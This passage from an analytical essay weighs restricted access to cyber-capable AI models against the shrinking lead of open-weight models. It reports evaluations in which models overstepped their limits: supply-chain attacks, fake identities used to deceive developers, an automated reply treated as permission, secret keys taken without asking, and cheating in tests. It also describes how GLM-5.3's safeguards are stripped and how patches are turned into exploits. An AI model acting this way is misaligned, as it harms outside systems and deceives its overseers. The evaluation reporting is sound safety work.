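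OpenAI could publish, for each tier, how many accounts it suspended, whether the cause was a false identity, theft or misuse by the real holder, and how long it took to notice. It could also hire testers to apply with false credentials and to take over accounts with the owners' consent. Without such tests, a low number of suspensions might only reflect poor detection.

### When nobody asked for the attack

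Verifying customers does not stop the model from acting outside the systems they have named. This matters more to verified defenders than to other customers, because they give the model harder offensive work under looser safeguards.

In September AISI reported on a simulation that tested whether models would leave difficult security exercises and attack outside software to make progress. Earlier attempts at each exercise had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk.

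Pre-release Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as permission, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

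AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this activity. They stay on for ordinary customers, so the 29.2% doesn't describe ordinary use. The test is closer to how verified defenders use the model, since OpenAI removes the cyber classifiers from some models for Daybreak users. Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions still runs for those users, but it runs while the task continues, and OpenAI warns that harm can happen before the monitor stops the action.

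The result also depended on the instructions. In an earlier round that OpenAI included in its safety report, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. This drop is the most useful finding for defenders because it suggests that a clear written scope prevents most misbehavior. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the September instructions to limit the exercise to local systems. It is also unclear why the 12% rate is so much lower than the later 29.2%.

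AISI's main doubt about its test is that Astra may have recognized it as a simulation. Astra often considered that possibility and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulated environment. A model is less worrying if it attacks only targets it has correctly identified as fake. But AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their permitted limits.

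### Why OpenAI's tests look better

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest problems from ExploitGym, adding "honeypots," planted services outside the assigned target that a model could break into to steal the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypots in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

Astra looks like much the safer model in one test and much the more dangerous in the other. The results can both be right because the tests offer different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI's honeypot resembles what went wrong at Hugging Face. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general, and that training may have worked best in cases like this one. AISI's simulation offered a longer and less familiar route that involved deceiving people. AISI also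 counted completed attacks, so a more skilled model could score worse without being more willing to try.

Socket complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement quoted the flattering comparison but left out AISI's findings, which appeared only in the longer safety report. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has a reason to stress them, but it was also among the companies that received credits from OpenAI in April.

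OpenAI claims still better behaviour for GPT-6 Cyber. On a honeypot version of ExploitGym, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, against 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Both models were tested without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds at deployment. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in bounds every time.

The gap between AISI's 29.2% and the 0.07% doesn't show that the problem is solved, because the figures measure different models in different situations and the lower one comes from a test OpenAI ran. The 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber is far below the 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it was built from. Training may explain some of that difference, but the September test used only the hardest problems, and the November test may have used a wider range. Even if the real rate were 0.07%, the model would go out of bounds in about 70 of every 100,000 equally tempting tasks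 that customers ran.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor grade what Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did next. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a program's secret key and used it to read messages without asking. Searching for credentials was one of the few kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor flagged more often in Astra than in Sol. These were not security tasks, and a verified defender's work would probably give the model more opportunities to misbehave.

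### Cases outside the simulations

Some models have acted outside their assigned scope on the real internet. AISI reviewed 122 runs of a security exercise and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. AISI declared a security incident and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. According to OpenAI, the task named the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not. AISI had given the models live internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the classifiers.

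In late September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. Most of these cases come from developers' tests, partly because testers turn safeguards off and partly because they check the logs. A customer might not notice if a model exceeded its limits for a few minutes.

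Models break the rules of an exercise more often than they attack outsiders. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five frontier models AISI examined sometimes cheated in security tests, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of those runs but completed no supply-chain attacks in the September simulation, so a good score on one such test is weak evidence of a good score on another.

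OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That may be true of the public products, but Daybreak customers work with some of those safeguards removed. AISI could run its September simulation on GPT-6 Cyber, once with Red customers' exact settings and once without them. OpenAI could also report how many real Daybreak tasks its monitors have stopped, and how many of those were found on review to be out of bounds.

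## How long before equal capability is available without verification

Even if the default restrictions and identity checks worked perfectly, they would cover only the models of the companies that use them. Once another developer publishes the weights of a model that is just as good at attacking software, an attacker can download it without applying for access. Saxe thinks this has more or less happened. OpenAI and Anthropic expect it to happen, and defend restricted access as a way to give defenders a head start until then.

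The head start helps only if open-weight models take longer to catch up than defenders take to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed.

### AISI's measurement of the lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers two open-weight models from Chinese labs, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. For each, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that did about as well on the same tests, then counted the months between the two releases.

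The tests included 70 short tasks, each covering a skill such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. The easiest need only a technical background, and the hardest usually require more than ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

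AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked the security skill or had lost track of a long plan.

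AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

AISI had not tuned the open-weight models for its tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The age of the closed models is a bigger problem for using the figure as a forecast, since those in the comparison date from February or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. It also warned against applying the result to capabilities other than cyber.

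### Other estimates

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, had published a shorter estimate in May. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averaged the lag since January on an index of general ability, but a model can be good at mathematics without being able to write an exploit. Epoch also has an index based only on cyber tests. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On Epoch's figures, open-weight models trail further in cybersecurity than in general ability, which slightly favours the developers' side of the argument.

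Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 5.7 months in offensive security, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus rated tasks by how long a human expert would need for them, and found that the length of task the best models complete half the time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Because the lag equals the doubling time, the best open-weight model should manage tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

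The lag in general ability may have shrunk since May. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days. Such estimates may be too low, because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI uses its own tests, so its figure is probably less affected.

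The lag also depends on the skill. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July. The model looked closer to the frontier on The Last Ones than on ExploitBench, the test built on Chrome flaws. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it in earlier tests, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never got its own code to run on the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is of capability and not of what customers get.

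In July, an attacker using Kimi K3 could therefore sometimes work through a weakly defended network, but was nowhere near taking over a modern browser.

### The April claim about Mythos Preview

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company Aisle reported that small open-weight models could recover much of the analysis of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. People who thought Anthropic was exaggerating cited the report as evidence that restricting the model was pointless.

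Aisle had given the models the relevant pieces of code, so its test showed that they could often recognise a flaw once somebody had pointed to the right place. That is useful but much easier than finding the flaw in a program with millions of lines. A model that reports flaws everywhere would also pass such a test, unless the testers included clean code to check for false alarms. Exploiting a flaw also requires more than recognising it.

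Epoch published a sceptical analysis of Mythos Preview in June. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki (2026), Epoch concluded that public evidence for a leap was much clearer in writing exploits than in finding flaws. That fits Aisle's result. If cheap models could already spot many flaws with some help, the new ability that Anthropic was restricting was mainly turning flaws into attacks.

Open-weight models reached the frontier in the same order. In June, two security companies found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI, however, still judged it "significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models. The claim that open models had caught up with Mythos Preview was therefore premature in April and still wrong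 about exploits in June.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time Zhipu was in effect running a trusted access program, in which only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

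By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding known flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen noted that nobody had independently verified the results.

Anthropic then ran its own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 29 September 2026) said that models similar to Mythos Preview in the hands of malicious actors "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) also reported a harder internal test, in which GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed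 all 100.

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3's weights can also alter the model so that it seldom refuses. Anthropic's researchers did this and found the model could still do most of its normal work.

Anthropic sells competing models, so it has a reason to make an unrestricted rival sound dangerous. But it also has a reason to play down how closely a free model matches its own, and the ExploitBench result instead highlights the similarity. CAISI, a government body, had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that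 GLM-5.3 could carry out some multistage attacks but also broke its instructions.

By then OpenAI had reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench for Astra, which it released with restrictions on 3 September. GLM-5.3 therefore matched the model that Anthropic had restricted in April, but not Astra.

Zhipu's method suggests that the lag can change quickly. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from a large collection of text. Zhipu had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were announced about two months apart, so a lab with a good general model may be able to add cyber skill much faster than it could build a new model.

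### When each restricted model would meet its match

AISI's range of four to seven months can be added to the dates on which developers began to restrict access.

| Restricted from | Model | Match expected | Open-weight model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | June to September 2026 | GLM-5.2, June: level on AISI's short tasks |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | August to November 2026 | GLM-5.3, August: level on ExploitBench |
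| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | January to April 2027 | Too early to say |

The February date is a poor test of the method because AISI used GPT-5.3-Codex to calculate the lag. The April date is a better test, because AISI had warned that open-weight models might not repeat Mythos Preview's jump on the old schedule. GLM-5.3 came close to repeating it in under five months, at least on one test of exploits, but this is only one case. Astra may take longer to match if its skills depend on computing power that open-weight developers lack, or less time if Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber skill has kept up with its general ability. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 93 days, which puts it level with models released on 1 September, two days before Astra.

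The calculation assumes that somebody keeps publishing the weights of strong models. Zhipu's two-week delay shows that even a company that favours open release can hesitate. The calculation also treats equal test scores as equal skill in real attacks, which is doubtful because AISI's test ranges have no defenders.

The calculation overstates the head start in two other ways. It assumes attackers wait for open weights, but they can get strong models sooner by stealing an account or finding a jailbreak. It also counts from the day of the announcement, when most defenders don't yet have access. Daybreak Blue users were still waiting to use Astra for advanced cyber work in November, when at least a quarter of the estimated head start had passed.

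### Subtracting the time for repairs

To benefit from the lag, a defender has to obtain the model, find a flaw, fix it and get the fix onto the machines that need it. The table compares a company that makes a web browser with one that makes controllers for water pumps. The repair times are invented but should be of a plausible order of magnitude. Four months is about 17 weeks, and seven months is about 30.

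| Weeks | Browser maker | Pump controller maker |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for access | 1 | 4 |
| Finding and confirming the flaw | 3 | 4 |
| Writing and testing the fix | 2 | 8 |
| Getting it installed | 2 | 26 |
| Total | 8 | 42 |
| Left over if the lag is 17 weeks | 9 | −25 |
| Left over if the lag is 30 weeks | 22 | −12 |

The browser maker finishes early on either assumption because its customers' browsers update themselves, so it can spend most of the lag looking for the next flaw. The pump company finishes late on both, mainly because utilities can install the fix only when they can stop the pumps. A faster approval from OpenAI would save it at most four weeks, and a better flaw-finding model would save it less than that. Early access still helps the pump company because, once it knows about the flaw, it can tell utilities to disconnect the controllers from the internet. That takes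 an afternoon, but the utilities have to hear about it and have somebody who can do it.

The table follows a single flaw, but defenders in 2026 had thousands. Suppose maintainers together can repair 200 serious flaws a week and start with 10,000, roughly the number that Anthropic and its partners reported in May. They would repair 3,400 in 17 weeks, 6,000 in 30 weeks and all 10,000 in 50 weeks. Finding another 10,000 flaws would help during those 50 weeks only by turning up worse ones to fix first. A longer lag or more people making repairs would help a great deal.

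All this assumes that attackers don't know about the flaw until an open-weight model finds it for them. They can learn about it much sooner from the published fix.

### Attacks made from published fixes

Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a security fix when Mozilla's developers make it, often before users receive it. Epoch tested what an attacker could do in that interval. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The user only had to open a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on their computer.

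According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), researchers gave GLM 5.3 the Firefox version and the public code changes made after it. The model worked out by itself which changes were security fixes and combined the flaws they fixed into an attack. It succeeded on every release between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. Mozilla fixed the problem in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch reported it.

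For flaws like these, the defender's head start ends when the fix becomes public. After that, months of early access no longer help, and protection depends on users getting the update within a day or two. Epoch advised software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and users receiving it, and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could chain them together.

For Chrome, by contrast, Epoch spent about $100,000 without reproducing the attack, so the method doesn't work against everything, though a stronger model might succeed. But in Anthropic's test, a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, started from a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one and produced a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. That exploit would have worked only on browsers that had not been updated.

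Restricted models were the first that could build exploits from patches. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built eight working exploits. It also built eight from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public. Anthropic concluded that people who install updates slowly now face a much larger threat. At the time, few people outside Anthropic and its partners could have matched those results. Since GLM-5.3's release, restricting Mythos has done little to stop attackers from building exploits from Firefox patches.

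The best argument for restricting access despite the short lag is that developers can repeat the head start with every model. If Mozilla always has a model five months ahead of the attackers' model, it should already have fixed any flaw the attackers' model can find. Mozilla had searched Firefox with new Claude models all year. Yet in each of the six cases in Epoch's test, GLM-5.3 also found and used an unpublished flaw to escape the sandbox. One such flaw doesn't refute the argument, because the searches may have removed a great many others, but it does show that searching with stronger models had not made Firefox safe from a weaker one.

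### What defenders did with the time

Firefox is also the best example of a head start well used. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it got Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributed the change to more capable models and to Mozilla's improved methods of steering them and filtering their results. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

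That was too optimistic for 2026. GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox in the autumn, after Mozilla had spent months searching with a rival's best models. This was a success for the new model, but it also shows how much the earlier searches had missed. Users benefit from a finding only once Mozilla has shipped a fix. Mozilla usually keeps the details of a bug private for several months after the fix, because some users update slowly.

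Mozilla also has paid engineers and software that updates itself, so it probably did better than most. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel is a harder case, because OpenAI can pay for the search but can't control how quickly others act on what it finds. After a kernel maintainer accepts a fix, each supplier of Linux has to include it in its own version, and then the owner of each server, router or television has to install it.

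Zhipu had the same problem with its own model's findings. Its public ledger on 18 August listed 2,436 flaws, of which it had disclosed 53, according to noze. Zhipu was keeping the details of the other 2,383 private under embargo. That is responsible while maintainers write fixes, but if Zhipu kept to its schedule, ten days later anyone could download the model that had found the flaws.

Incorrect reports also take up maintainers' time. Mozilla recalled that, a few months before its spring success, people had mostly dismissed AI-written bug reports to open-source projects as junk. Asking a model to find a problem takes almost no effort, but answering a plausible but mistaken report takes a lot of time and work.

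Report quality has since improved where professionals check the results. ENISA and CERT-EU, the emergency response team for the EU's own institutions, confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they assessed. But correct reports take volunteer maintainers more time than false ones, because they have to repair the flaws, whereas they can learn to ignore someone who sends false reports.

The blogger jyn wrote in *a year to fix security*, after the release of GLM-5.3-Flash, that Project Glasswing and Daybreak were "running out of time" and that the remaining hard part was deploying the fixes. This seems right for most software. Trusted access has sped up the search for vulnerabilities, which AI had already made easier. OpenAI's billion-dollar subsidy, which comes with training and technical support, helps more directly with deployment.

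Attackers have fewer of these delays. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, called that overstated and said that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face had the staff to run such a system itself, but a hospital has to wait for a supplier to build the protection into a product.

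### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can learn from a model without stealing its weights by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The copy costs much less than the original did, so a successful campaign could shorten the lag. OpenAI described one such campaign in a September 2026 report.

There is only weak evidence that open-weight models got their cyber skill through distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they didn't prove it, and Zhipu did not answer Axios' request for comment. Zhipu says GLM-5.3 improved through practice on security tasks. If that is true, preventing distillation would not have stopped the improvement.

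Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may help to explain why some models fall short. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* linked that gap to distillation. A student model can learn only from the answers it sees. If Kimi K3's developers had trained it on answers from American models with default restrictions, those answers would have included plenty of good programming and few working exploits. This is speculation about Kimi K3, but it suggests that default restrictions, besides blocking criminals, keep the most dangerous examples out of a copier's training data.

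The benefit depends on keeping copiers out of the permissive tiers, because a Daybreak Red account would supply the examples that models refuse to give ordinary accounts. OpenAI aimed its monitoring and other rules for Red customers at thieves and attackers, but they should also slow copiers. Distillation needs a great many answers, and a sudden surge of exploit requests from one customer would be easy to notice. A patient copier who spread the requests over many accounts would be harder to catch.

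### What OpenAI may do if a rival is less careful

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

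The provision rests on the same reasoning as the critics' case against restricting access. If attackers can get equal help from GLM-5.3, refusing a volunteer maintainer protects nobody. By that logic, OpenAI could already loosen the limits on its older models. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability as a precaution, and AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good on short cyber tasks by June. GLM-5.3 is stronger still, and its safeguards are weak and can be removed by anyone. OpenAI tightened access to its newest models, with stricter defaults for Astra and extra checks for GPT-6 Cyber. That is consistent with the provision, because no open-weight model had been shown to match either one.

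The conditions are less demanding than they look. Once a rival's model is public, a company that wants to relax its rules can nearly always argue that its own release adds little risk, and its competitors can then use that release to argue the same. The last condition, staying more protective than the other developer, is supposed to prevent such a race, but it is easy to meet when that developer's safeguards fail 64% to 100% of the time. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions are met, and it has an obvious commercial interest in deciding that they are.

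OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise the framework for Critical models, and it could use the revision to commit to relaxing its access rules only on evidence that outsiders can check. AISI, CAISI and Epoch already publish comparisons of open and closed models. OpenAI could state in advance which result in those comparisons would lead it to open a given model to Daybreak Blue users, or to everyone. Defenders would then know what has to happen before they get access, and OpenAI would find it harder to relax the rules merely because it was losing customers to a competitor.
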